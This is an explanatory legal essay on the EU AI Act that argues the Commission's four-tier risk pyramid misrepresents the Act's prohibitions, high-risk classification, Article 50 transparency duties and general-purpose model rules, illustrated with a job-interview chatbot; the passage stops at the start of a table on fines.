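# The EU AI Act "risk pyramid" and the four risk tiers that the law does not define

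## Where the pyramid came from

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses a risk pyramid to explain the EU AI Act. The graphic sorts AI into four levels, from unacceptable risk at the tip, through high risk and limited risk, to minimal risk at the base. The Act is structured differently. It prohibits a list of practices, classifies some AI systems as high-risk, requires disclosures for certain systems and content, and regulates general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. It has no "limited risk" or "minimal risk" class. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, the legal scholar Gil Gasiola notes that high-risk is the only level the Act explicitly defines, and that even the article containing the prohibitions doesn't assign them a named risk level.

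### The law behind the graphic

The Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state without first being written into national law. The Commission drafts the proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, negotiate and adopt the final text. The binding rules are in numbered articles. The recitals come before the articles and explain them, but are not binding on their own. A Commission proposal also comes with an explanatory memorandum, which introduces the draft to the legislators and never becomes part of the law.

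Most duties under the Act fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally, as a bank does when it scores loan applicants with software it has bought. (Deployers were called "users" in the 2021 draft.) A system is the working product, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the trained component inside it, such as GPT-4. The distinction matters for the pyramid's history because the Commission drew the pyramid in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it has no place for general-purpose models. The rules for those models were added during the negotiations.

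The argument for risk levels starts with the law's broad definition of AI, which covers both spam filters and software that ranks job applicants. Under the principle of proportionality, EU legislators may not burden people more than a legitimate aim requires, so identical duties for both programs would be hard to defend. Gil Gasiola therefore treats the risk levels as a correction to an overly wide scope, since the law covers nearly all AI but imposes heavy duties only where the risk is high.

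The European Commission received 1,215 contributions to its 2020 public consultation, and most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021). Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks that regulation should follow risk, though he argues that important provisions of the finished Act do not. After the consultation, officials compared policy options that ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. They chose requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. This option needs only two classes, high-risk and everything else, but a picture with more levels already existed in Germany.

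### The German pyramid of 2019

In July 2018 the German federal government set up a Data Ethics Commission to advise it on data, algorithms and AI. Its members came from research, politics and industry, and included privacy and consumer advocates, according to BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from the federal data protection commissioner. On 23 October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission (2019) presented an opinion with 75 recommendations. One was that the EU should pass a regulation on "algorithmic systems", a category wider than AI.

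The German experts wanted to sort these systems by "criticality", their word for potential for harm. An assessor would ask how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole, which may exceed the sum of the individual harms. Likelihood depends, among other things, on how large a part the algorithm plays in a decision and on whether anyone can reverse the result. It can also matter whether the state or a private company runs the system, and how much market power that company has. The result places the system on one of five levels:

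- Level 1, zero or negligible potential for harm: no special measures.
- Level 2, some potential for harm: measures such as a published risk assessment, transparency duties and checks after the fact.
- Level 3, regular or significant potential for harm: additional measures such as approval before use.
- Level 4, serious potential for harm: further measures such as a live interface through which supervisors can watch the system continuously.
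- Level 5, untenable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban.

A pyramid suits this scheme well because each system is placed at one level according to its criticality, which the experts wanted legislators to measure with a single set of criteria. The experts made one duty independent of level. Operators should have to label a system "regardless of system criticality" wherever people might confuse a human with a machine in an ethically problematic way. This would cover a harmless chatbot on Level 1 as well as a dangerous one on Level 4. Eighteen months later, the European Commission gave nearly the same duty its own layer.

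The European Commission may have taken its pyramid from the German one, but this is an inference. Its staff certainly knew the German proposal. In its impact assessment for the draft law, the Commission mentioned the five-level system in one sentence, beside a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme. That sentence is in a passage on national initiatives that might fragment the single market, so it presents the German scheme as a reason for EU action and hardly as a model for it. The supporting study that the European Commission (2021) commissioned has a section on the German risk classification, and Gil Gasiola reports that it reproduces the German pyramid in full. He concludes that the German work "may have inspired" both the approach and the picture, but notes that the Commission does not say so.

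Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the German body, discussed the Commission's draft in a July 2021 talk, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wendehorst, 2021). She saw a similar "criticality pyramid" with similar colours, but warned that the likeness should not distract from very important differences. The draft relied mostly on providers to assess their own systems, and she would have liked more outside assessment. It also gave affected people no individual rights and no explanation of decisions about them.

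A more important difference for the pyramid is that the German levels result from measuring each system's potential for harm, while the Commission's draft relied mainly on lists of prohibited practices, sensitive uses and product-safety laws. These lists reflect judgements about risk, but they were written for separate reasons and may not correspond to levels on a single scale.

### Three descriptions in three days

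The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Within three days its staff and leadership had described the structure in three different ways.

The European Commission's explanatory memorandum distinguished three classes: unacceptable risk, high risk, and "low or minimal risk". *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021), a client summary by the law firm Allen & Overy, soon repeated them. The classes sort AI systems by whether they are banned, allowed on strict conditions, or largely left alone. The transparency duties have no class of their own. They appear two pages later, in the commentary on a separate part of the draft, where the Commission justified them by "specific risks of manipulation". The Commission wanted people to know when they are talking to a machine, when software is reading their emotions or categorising them by their biometric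 data, and when a realistic image or recording is artificial, so that they can make an informed choice or step back. This reason concerns one kind of risk, deception, and does not depend on whether the system is otherwise safe.

However, the memorandum is not consistent on this point. In its passage on proportionality, the Commission presented "very limited transparency obligations" as the rules for "other, non-high-risk" systems. A reader who started there could easily conclude that transparency duties are meant for a middle band of mildly risky AI.

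Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy, described such a band at the press conference on the same day. In *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, Vestager (2021) announced "four different categories" and presented them as a pyramid, starting from the bottom. The base held the great majority of applications, such as spam filters and programs that cut waste in factories, which anyone may use without new restrictions. The next level held "limited-risk uses", such as a chatbot that helps a customer book a ticket, which must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk uses were above these and included software that filters job applications or judges whether someone should get a mortgage. They had five sets of obligations, covering data quality, documentation, information for users, human oversight,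 and accuracy and security. The top level held the few uses that the Commission wanted to ban, such as a talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous, or a social scoring system that ranks people by their behaviour.

The speech has a political message that the memorandum's three classes lack. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), an analysis from a research chair in Grenoble, interprets the height of the Commission's pyramid as severity and its width as quantity, whereas the German pyramid had a single meaning. The wide base was meant to reassure critics who feared that the law would stifle European AI, since it showed that most applications would face no new rules.

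Vestager also qualified her pyramid by placing remote biometric identification, the scanning of many people at once to recognise individuals, in both the high-risk and the prohibited category. The Commission treated every use of it as high-risk, and wanted to ban real-time use by police in public places in principle, with narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing child. This departs only mildly from the pyramid, because Vestager was classifying uses of AI, and different uses of one technology can sit on different levels. The police uses that fall under the exceptions are harder to place, since they are permitted cases inside a prohibition. Wendehorst thought that the draft "rather heavily regulated" real-time police use instead of really prohibiting it, and called the practice somewhat alien to the article on prohibitions.

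Two days later Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, presented the proposal at a webinar of CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The pyramid in her slides, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Sioli, 2021), also has four layers, each shown with its legal consequence. Unacceptable risk, with social scoring as the example, is "Prohibited". High-risk AI, such as recruitment software and medical devices, is permitted if it meets the requirements and passes a conformity assessment, a check against those requirements before it reaches the market. The third layer has no risk level in its name. It is called "AI with specific transparency obligations", and its example is bots that impersonate people. The bottom layer, minimal or no risk, has no restrictions. A note marked with an asterisk next to the pyramid reads "Not mutually exclusive".

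| Description | Classes | Place of the transparency duties | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, explanatory memorandum, 21 April 2021 | Three: unacceptable, high, low or minimal | No class of their own; a separate part of the draft | None mentioned in the three-way division |
| Vestager, speech, 21 April 2021 | Four: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk, minimal or no risk | The "limited-risk" category | Remote biometric identification is both high-risk and prohibited |
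| Sioli, slide, 23 April 2021 | Four: unacceptable, high, specific transparency obligations, minimal or no risk | A layer named after the duty | "Not mutually exclusive" |

### What the asterisk was for

The note makes most sense for the two middle layers, because a banned system has no further duties to meet and a system without restrictions has none by definition. The slide's own examples can be combined into a product that has both high-risk and transparency duties. A bot that interviews job applicants is recruitment software, so its provider has to meet the high-risk requirements. People might also mistake it for a human, so applicants have to be told that they are talking to a machine. Both sets of duties apply to the same use at the same time. Vestager's biometric example does not show this kind of overlap, and she mentioned none between chatbots and high-risk AI.

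Gabriele Mazzini, another Commission official, showed the same pyramid with the same asterisked note on 29 April. His slides, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mazzini, 2021), instead call the transparency layer "'Transparency' risk", a label the Commission later returned to. Orssich (2021), also of the Commission, kept both the label and the note in a talk on 8 June. So in the first weeks, the officials who explained the draft to specialists routinely told them that the layers could overlap.

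Without the note, a reader will naturally put each system in only one layer of the pyramid. Someone who puts the interview bot under "high risk" may forget to tell applicants that it is a bot. Someone who puts it under "limited risk", because Vestager's example of limited risk was a chatbot, makes a much worse mistake and misses the data, documentation and oversight requirements altogether. The change of name from "AI with specific transparency obligations" to "limited risk" adds to the problem, because the new name suggests that the danger is small, while the old one described only what the law requires.

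Gil Gasiola resolves the difficulty by treating the transparency duties as parallel to the risk levels, not as a level of their own. This is close to what the German experts had proposed for their labelling duty in 2019. The asterisk was a simpler fix, and a weak one even in Sioli's own presentation. Her next slide lists the transparency duties under the heading "Most AI systems will not be high-risk", which suggests that systems with these duties are not high-risk, the reading the note was meant to prevent. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* is an example of specialists adopting that reading. It starts from a 2021 Commission slide but calls the yellow transparency layer "Low Risk", and later assigns the transparency duties to systems that fall into none of the higher categories.

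## What the Act says about each layer

The European Commission states on its website that the Act "defines 4 levels of risk for AI systems". The table compares each layer of the pyramid with the corresponding article.

| Layer of the pyramid | Article | Test | Does the Act name the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Article 5 | The practice matches a description on the list, and no exception applies | No |
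| High risk | Article 6 | The system belongs to a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or has a listed use and no exemption | Yes |
| Limited or transparency risk | Article 50 | The system or its content meets the trigger of a particular duty | No |
| Minimal risk | None, though Article 95 encourages voluntary codes | Nothing above applies | No |

### Article 5: a list of bans

Article 5 begins "The following AI practices shall be prohibited" and then lists them, without giving a general test for unacceptable risk. The closest wording Gil Gasiola finds is "certain unacceptable AI practices", in recital 26. The European Commission doesn't always use the pyramid's name for this layer. In its question-and-answer page *Scope and objectives*, the first class has the heading "Prohibited AI systems".

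To find out whether Article 5 applies, a company has to compare its system with each description on the list. Many descriptions include conditions. For example, Article 5 bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime only if the software relies solely on profiling or personality traits. It bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, and makes an exception there for medical and safety reasons. Article 5 doesn't prohibit a practice that matches no description, however dangerous it is, unless legislators amend the list.

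They did so in July 2026 with the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two points to the original eight, lettered (a) to (h). Point (ba) covers AI that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The list now has ten points, but the Commission's website lists nine practices because it combines the two new ones.

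The new bans have different tests for providers and deployers. A provider may not market a system whose purpose is to produce such material, or a general image generator from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain it, unless the generator has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the forbidden purpose. If an advertising agency makes pictures of furniture with a generator that lacks the safeguards, the provider has broken the law by marketing the generator, but the agency may legally use it, as the legislators confirm in the recitals. A picture that sorts AI systems into levels cannot easily show that the same product is illegal to market but legal to use.

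### Article 6: two routes to high-risk

The first route to the high-risk class is through product-safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

The AI Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that shortens the wait for a lift would therefore usually not count. The legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the high-risk classification still applies but most of the Act's requirements don't. The Commission has to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The rules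 for two high-risk systems may therefore come from different laws, even though high-risk is the one level that the Act defines.

The second route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk by this route, a system must have one of the specific uses listed under these areas, such as selecting job applicants under employment. The high-risk requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

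### The Article 6(3) exemption and the words "limited risks"

In the Commission's 2021 draft, every system with a listed use was high-risk. Gil Gasiola recounts that the European Parliament and the Council both wanted to add a second condition, that the system pose a significant risk in its actual context. Under the final compromise, a listed use makes a system high-risk by default, but the provider can take it out of the class by assessing it and concluding that it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a system can meet this standard if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

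The exemption requires the system to do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions or deviations from them, or do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files. A system that does one of these still doesn't qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their behaviour or performance at work. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Commission calls the exemption a "filter" and treats profiling as an exception to it.

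The legislators explain the first condition in recital 53, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*. Their examples are software that turns unstructured data into structured data, sorts incoming documents into categories, or finds duplicates among a large number of applications. They write that such tasks "pose only limited risks", which don't increase when the software is used in an Annex III context.

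This is almost exactly the pyramid's phrase, but it means something different. Recital 53 gives the reason for exempting some office software from the high-risk class and doesn't create a class of its own, while the pyramid's "limited risk" layer is about chatbots and deepfakes. In recital 17, the legislators similarly leave biometric identity checks, such as unlocking a phone with one's face, out of the definition of remote biometric identification because such checks probably have only a "minor impact on fundamental rights". As for "minimal risk", Gil Gasiola reports that the Act neither mentions such a level nor has criteria for one.

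A provider that uses the exemption must still document its assessment before it markets the system, show the assessment to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. In the AI Omnibus, the European Union kept all three duties but deleted two items from the registration form, a short summary of the provider's reasons for considering the system not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still register which of the four conditions it relies on, but it now has to disclose its reasons only if a national authority asks for them.

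### Article 50: separate duties with separate triggers

Article 50 contains four main transparency duties:

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its artificial origin.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
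- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The duties have applied since August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Each trigger depends on what a system does or what content it produces. A company can tell whether the first duty applies without estimating how much harm its chatbot could cause. The duties also apply separately. In Gil Gasiola's example, a bot that talks to customers but generates no synthetic content has to meet only the first one. This is one reason he keeps Article 50 apart from the risk levels, by which he means classes of systems that each have their own set of rules. Article 50 works like an ordinary legal rule, in which a condition leads directly to a consequence, and it also applies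 to high-risk systems.

Gil Gasiola also rejects keeping the level by allowing combinations such as "high risk + limited risk", because this adds a step without any benefit. A company would have to use the trigger in Article 50 to decide that its system is "limited risk", then return to the same article to find out which duty applies. The Commission's wording has become more precise over time but keeps the idea of a class. Its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which the website Deceptive Patterns reposted, describe Article 50 systems as posing "limited transparency risk".

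### The remainder

A system belongs in the bottom layer if none of the layers above applies to it. The Act sets no mandatory requirements for such systems, apart from a general duty to support AI literacy among staff. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, through which companies can choose to follow some of the high-risk requirements. These codes are for "AI systems, other than high-risk AI systems", so they cover customer-service chatbots as well as spam filters. Article 95 thus divides AI into two classes, high-risk and everything else, much like the policy option that officials chose before the 2021 draft.

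A system can be classed as "minimal risk" simply because its use isn't on a list, even if no one has measured its risk. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the lists, addresses, for example, one member state's question about chatbots that offer emotional support but aren't sold as medical devices. The Commission says that the most harmful ones may fall under Article 5 and that those with emotion recognition are high-risk. Most of the others match no use in Annex III, even though the Commission accepts that they could harm people's mental health. Their providers have to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, but they don't have to meet the high-risk requirements.

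Gil Gasiola considers this a significant loophole. Providers of unlisted systems have no duty to assess the risk, and if the risk proves serious, no procedure moves the individual system to a higher level. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III without a full amendment by Parliament and the Council, but only within the eight existing areas. Such additions may eventually close some gaps, but until then, a system's place at the bottom of the pyramid is weak evidence that it is safe.

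### Gasiola's decision diagram

Gil Gasiola wants to replace the pyramid with a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads each system to exactly one class. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Does the system match a practice in Article 5? If it does and no exception applies, it is prohibited.
2. Does it meet both conditions of the product-safety route? If so, it is high-risk, and the provider can't use the Article 6(3) exemption.
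3. Does it have a use listed in Annex III? If not, it is minimal-risk.
4. Does it pose a significant risk? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it belongs to a class that he calls "non-high risk".

Gil Gasiola's example is a system that determines which applicants a university admits. Article 5 doesn't list this practice, and the system isn't a regulated product or a safety component of one. But point 3(a) of Annex III lists systems that determine admission to educational institutions at all levels. Gil Gasiola stops at the fourth question, which depends on the particular system, but the wording of the exemption makes the answer fairly clear. A system that determines admissions materially influences the outcome and probably profiles the applicants, so it is high-risk. The provider of a program that only finds duplicate applications has a good case for the exemption, which would make the program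 "non-high risk".

The duplicate finder doesn't fit any layer of the pyramid. It isn't high-risk, but its provider has to document and register it, so it doesn't belong in a bottom layer without mandatory requirements either. Gil Gasiola therefore adds an intermediate level between high and minimal risk. That level reflects the provider's duties but may overstate the risk. According to recital 53, the university setting doesn't make such a program any more dangerous, so it may be as harmless as a spam filter. The duties seem intended to let authorities check that providers don't abuse the exemption. It makes sense to treat these systems as a separate legal class, but "intermediate risk" would be a misleading name for it.

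In the diagram, Gil Gasiola also proposes how to treat the exceptions to Article 5, which the four simplified steps don't cover. Some exceptions only mark where a ban ends. For instance, crime prediction that doesn't rely solely on profiling is outside the ban because the legislators didn't consider its risk excessive, so it continues to the next question. Other exceptions permit a practice despite an excessive risk because its benefits are greater, as with emotion recognition at work for safety reasons. Gil Gasiola would automatically classify systems in this second group as high-risk, because they could otherwise be classified as minimal risk.

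The Act doesn't contain this rule, which would change little for emotion recognition because Annex III already lists it. The AI Omnibus's ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material has an exception for activities such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to check its safeguards. If that exception also rests on a balance of interests, his rule would have the drawback of applying the full high-risk requirements to safety testing.

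He bases both proposals on the premise that every system must have exactly one level. He defends this premise as necessary for a coherent risk-based approach, but admits that Article 5 perfectly fits the structure of an ordinary prohibition. He keeps an "unacceptable" level mainly so that prohibited systems have a place in the classification. A reader who doesn't need every system to have a place can treat Articles 5 and 50 both as rules with their own conditions, and use "level" only for high-risk systems.

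### The case for a transparency tier

Defenders of the pyramid can point to Article 112, on the evaluation and review of the Act. Paragraph 11 (European Commission, *Article 112*) requires the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to develop a method "for the evaluation of risk levels" and for adding systems to three lists: Annex III, the prohibited practices in Article 5, and the "AI systems requiring additional transparency measures pursuant to Article 50". So a binding provision mentions risk levels in the plural, and its three lists match the top three layers of the pyramid. Minimal risk would then be whatever is on none of the lists.

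This is good evidence that the legislators saw Article 50 as a response to risk, and it counts against separating the article from the risk-based approach as sharply as Gil Gasiola does. It is much weaker evidence that Article 50 creates a risk tier. The method has to use "the criteria outlined in the relevant Articles", and Article 50 has triggers but no criteria for how risky a system is. The word "additional" fits duties that are added to others, and the paragraph allows a system to be on two lists. The paragraph also instructs officials who review the law, so no company's duties depend on it.

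The Commission's 2026 review repeats in its introduction that the Act has "four different risk categories", with "transparency risk" as the third, but it sets out criteria for only two lists, the high-risk uses in Annex III and the banned practices in Article 5. To join Annex III, a new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there, given the severity and probability of harm. To justify a new ban, a practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU law must leave a gap. Because of the second condition, even Article 5 isn't simply a list of the greatest risks. When a member state suggested banning AI that develops or distributes malware, the Commission replied that other laws seemed to cover the danger sufficiently.

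The review has no criteria for Article 50, mostly because of timing. The annual review covers only Article 5 and Annex III, and the first report on the Article 50 list isn't due until August 2028. The omission is therefore weak evidence against a transparency tier, but the review also provides no way to measure one.

The officials sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents into six categories, including one for incidents that Article 50 probably covers, such as deepfakes without a watermark. They expected the transparency duties to reduce these problems and looked more closely only at incidents relevant to Article 5 or Annex III, about 30% of the total. They treated Article 50 as a separate class in this sorting, as the pyramid does. But elsewhere in the review, they note that emotion recognition can be high-risk and also require disclosure under Article 50.

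The emotional-support chatbots are the best case for the pyramid, because for them transparency is a lighter alternative to high-risk regulation. The Commission wants to see how well the existing rules, including disclosure, deal with the risks in practice before it considers adding these chatbots to Annex III.

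## Duties that overlap and rules outside the pyramid

Most emotional-support chatbots have transparency duties instead of high-risk requirements, but many other systems have both. Under Article 50(6), the transparency duties do not affect the high-risk requirements in Chapter III. The legislators explain in recital 132 that a system that talks to people or generates content can pose risks of impersonation or deception whether or not it is high-risk. A provider therefore has to check Articles 6 and 50 separately and may have to meet both sets of requirements.

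The Commission accepts that the duties can overlap, as Sioli's asterisk already implied in 2021. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) begin with four risk categories, including one for systems with "transparency risks". A few pages later, the Commission explains that a system with Article 50 duties may also be high-risk or even prohibited, and in a footnote it calls the high-risk and transparency duties "cumulative". *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*, a news item from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the transparency requirements as separate from the Act's risk classification. That is a fair summary of how the duties work, but it contradicts the four categories on the first page of the guidelines.

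### A chatbot that interviews applicants

Suppose a software company sells a chatbot that interviews job applicants and ranks them for an employer. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model that the software company licenses from an AI developer. The software company is the provider of the system, the employer is its deployer, and the AI developer is the provider of the model.

The chatbot is high-risk because Annex III lists the evaluation of job candidates. Recruiters' ability to overrule it makes little difference. On its help site for the Act, the European Commission discusses a similar tool that scores applicants and produces rankings such as a top five. Recruiters may override the results, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input for their decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that human oversight alone doesn't stop a system from being high-risk,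 since it doesn't change the provider's intended purpose for the system.

The software company will have to meet requirements on the five subjects that Vestager listed in 2021, from data quality to security, and also manage the system's risks and keep logs. For a ranking tool, the work on data includes checking whether the tool gives women or people with disabilities unfairly low scores. Before selling the chatbot, the company must carry out a conformity assessment and register the system. It may do the assessment itself for a recruitment tool. The employer will have to follow the company's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the chatbot, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

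Article 50 also requires the software company to design the chatbot so that applicants learn, by the start of the interview, that they are talking to AI. The company can't easily rely on the exception for obvious cases. The European Commission limits this exception to situations with "almost no doubt left", and rules it out where the public can use the system and vulnerable people may not recognise it as AI. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a general notice that the website uses AI. The company must also add machine-readable marks to the chatbot's generated text or speech. A score alone needs no mark, because the Commission excludes short sequences of numbers from this duty.

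If the chatbot appears on video as a realistic human interviewer, the employer may also have to label the video as a deepfake. The Commission interprets "deepfake" to include depictions of people who don't exist but plausibly could.

Applicants should therefore be told at least that their interviewer is a machine, as Article 50 requires, and that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, as the high-risk rules require. The Commission treats these as separate duties but allows companies to combine the two notices in one message.

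Chapter V gives the AI developer a third set of duties. It must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply whether or not anyone uses the model for recruitment.

### Changing one fact at a time

**The chatbot infers employees' emotions.** Suppose the employer also uses the chatbot for regular conversations with staff, and the software infers from their voices whether they are angry or sad. Article 5 prohibits this at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to recruitment, so the employer couldn't use the feature on applicants either.

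The voice matters here because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. If the software drew the same conclusion from the wording of typed answers, this ban wouldn't apply, although the chatbot could still be high-risk as a tool for monitoring workers. If the employer has a genuine medical or safety reason to analyse voices, the ban doesn't apply, but the Article 50 duties do, and so do the high-risk duties, because the European Commission regards all permitted emotion recognition as high-risk.

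If the software no longer interviews anyone and only converts CVs into a standard layout, it is a good candidate for the Article 6(3) exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task. A law-firm blog post, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the exemption's four conditions as exhaustive and interpret them narrowly. A provider whose system meets one of them doesn't have to show separately that the system poses no significant risk. On this reading, the exemption depends more on the type of task than on a measurement of risk.

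The rule on profiling could still deny the software the exemption. A CV is full of personal data, but profiling requires an evaluation of the person. Moving someone's work history to the top of the page doesn't evaluate them, but adding the label "strong match" would, and it would make the software high-risk even if recruiters mostly ignored the label. In *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing for employers, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the profiling rule to deny the exemption to a substantial proportion of HR tools, since most of them use personal data to evaluate people.

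Reformatting is also exempt from the marking duty in Article 50, but the Commission requires marks on AI-generated summaries. If the software company adds a neutral summary of each CV, it has to mark the summary, though the software may still qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. If the company instead adds a score out of ten, the software becomes high-risk, but the score needs no mark. Neither set of duties contains the other, so high-risk systems are not simply transparency-risk systems with extra requirements.

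A chatbot that only answers questions about office hours has no use listed in Annex III, so it isn't high-risk. Its provider still has to disclose that it is AI and mark the text it generates. It fits the pyramid's "limited risk" layer and closely resembles Vestager's ticket-booking chatbot. But the provider's duties also depend on who uses the chatbot. If only trained employees can use it and they know that it is AI, the Commission considers it obvious that they are dealing with AI, and the provider no longer has to disclose it.

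### Which duties already apply

The overlap has practical consequences because the duties start on different dates. The table shows the timetable as of December 2026.

| Start date | Rules | Effect on the interview chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans; AI literacy | The employer may not use it to infer emotions from voices or faces, outside the exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V | The AI developer has model duties; if its model was already on the market, it has until 2 August 2027 |
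| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 | Applicants must learn that they are talking to AI; a newly launched chatbot must mark its output |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty for generative systems marketed before 2 August 2026; the two new bans | An older version must now mark its output too |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | The high-risk duties begin |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products | None |

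A provider that treats the tiers as exclusive would classify the chatbot as "high risk", see that the rules for that tier start on 2 December 2027, and conclude that it can wait. If it did not tell applicants that they were talking to AI, it would be breaking the law for sixteen months before the high-risk rules started.

According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus, the legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As a result, much the same duties under the Act currently apply to the chatbot that ranks applicants and the chatbot that gives office hours, even though they are on different levels of the pyramid.

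For some products this may last much longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the new rules start only has to meet them if its design later changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully marketed, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches its interview chatbot in mid-2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. AI products change often, so few companies will probably benefit from the exemption for long. The European Commission confirms that the exemption doesn't extend to Article 50, so the chatbot's provider would have the duties of the pyramid's third layer without those of the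 second.

### The model underneath

The AI developer's duties under Chapter V are the same in every version of the example. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

Chapter V has two levels of its own. All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models. This harm can spread through the many products built on these models.

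To identify such models early, the legislators chose training computation as a first approximation of capability. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. *Recital 111*, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, includes in this total the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model. The legislators expect the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

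A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so a provider can know this before training ends. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 112*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The provider can later ask for a reassessment.

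Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and then assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission's voluntary code of practice sets out company procedures for meeting these duties. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) analyses a commitment to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

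These rules don't fit well in a pyramid of uses, because the same model can run a spam filter, the office-hours chatbot, the interview chatbot and a prohibited emotion detector. Ranking models by their most dangerous use would put almost every general-purpose model at the top, while ranking them by their most common use might put even the most capable model at the bottom. A developer couldn't work out from either position what Chapter V requires. A very capable model can have systemic risk even if most of its customers only use it to answer questions about office hours.

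The Commission's website describes the four levels as levels "for AI systems" and explains the rules for models under a separate heading. The pyramid omits the rules for models, but this misleads mainly people who see the graphic without the page around it.

But the law doesn't completely separate models from uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a revised Article 25(4), which requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. So when the high-risk rules start, the AI developer will have this additional duty to the software company because of what that company built, but not to the maker of the office-hours chatbot.

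### One ceiling for high-risk and transparency breaches

The pyramid might suggest that fines fall from one level to the next. The maximum fines actually have only two steps for the breaches discussed here:

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large company | Provision |
|---|---|---|
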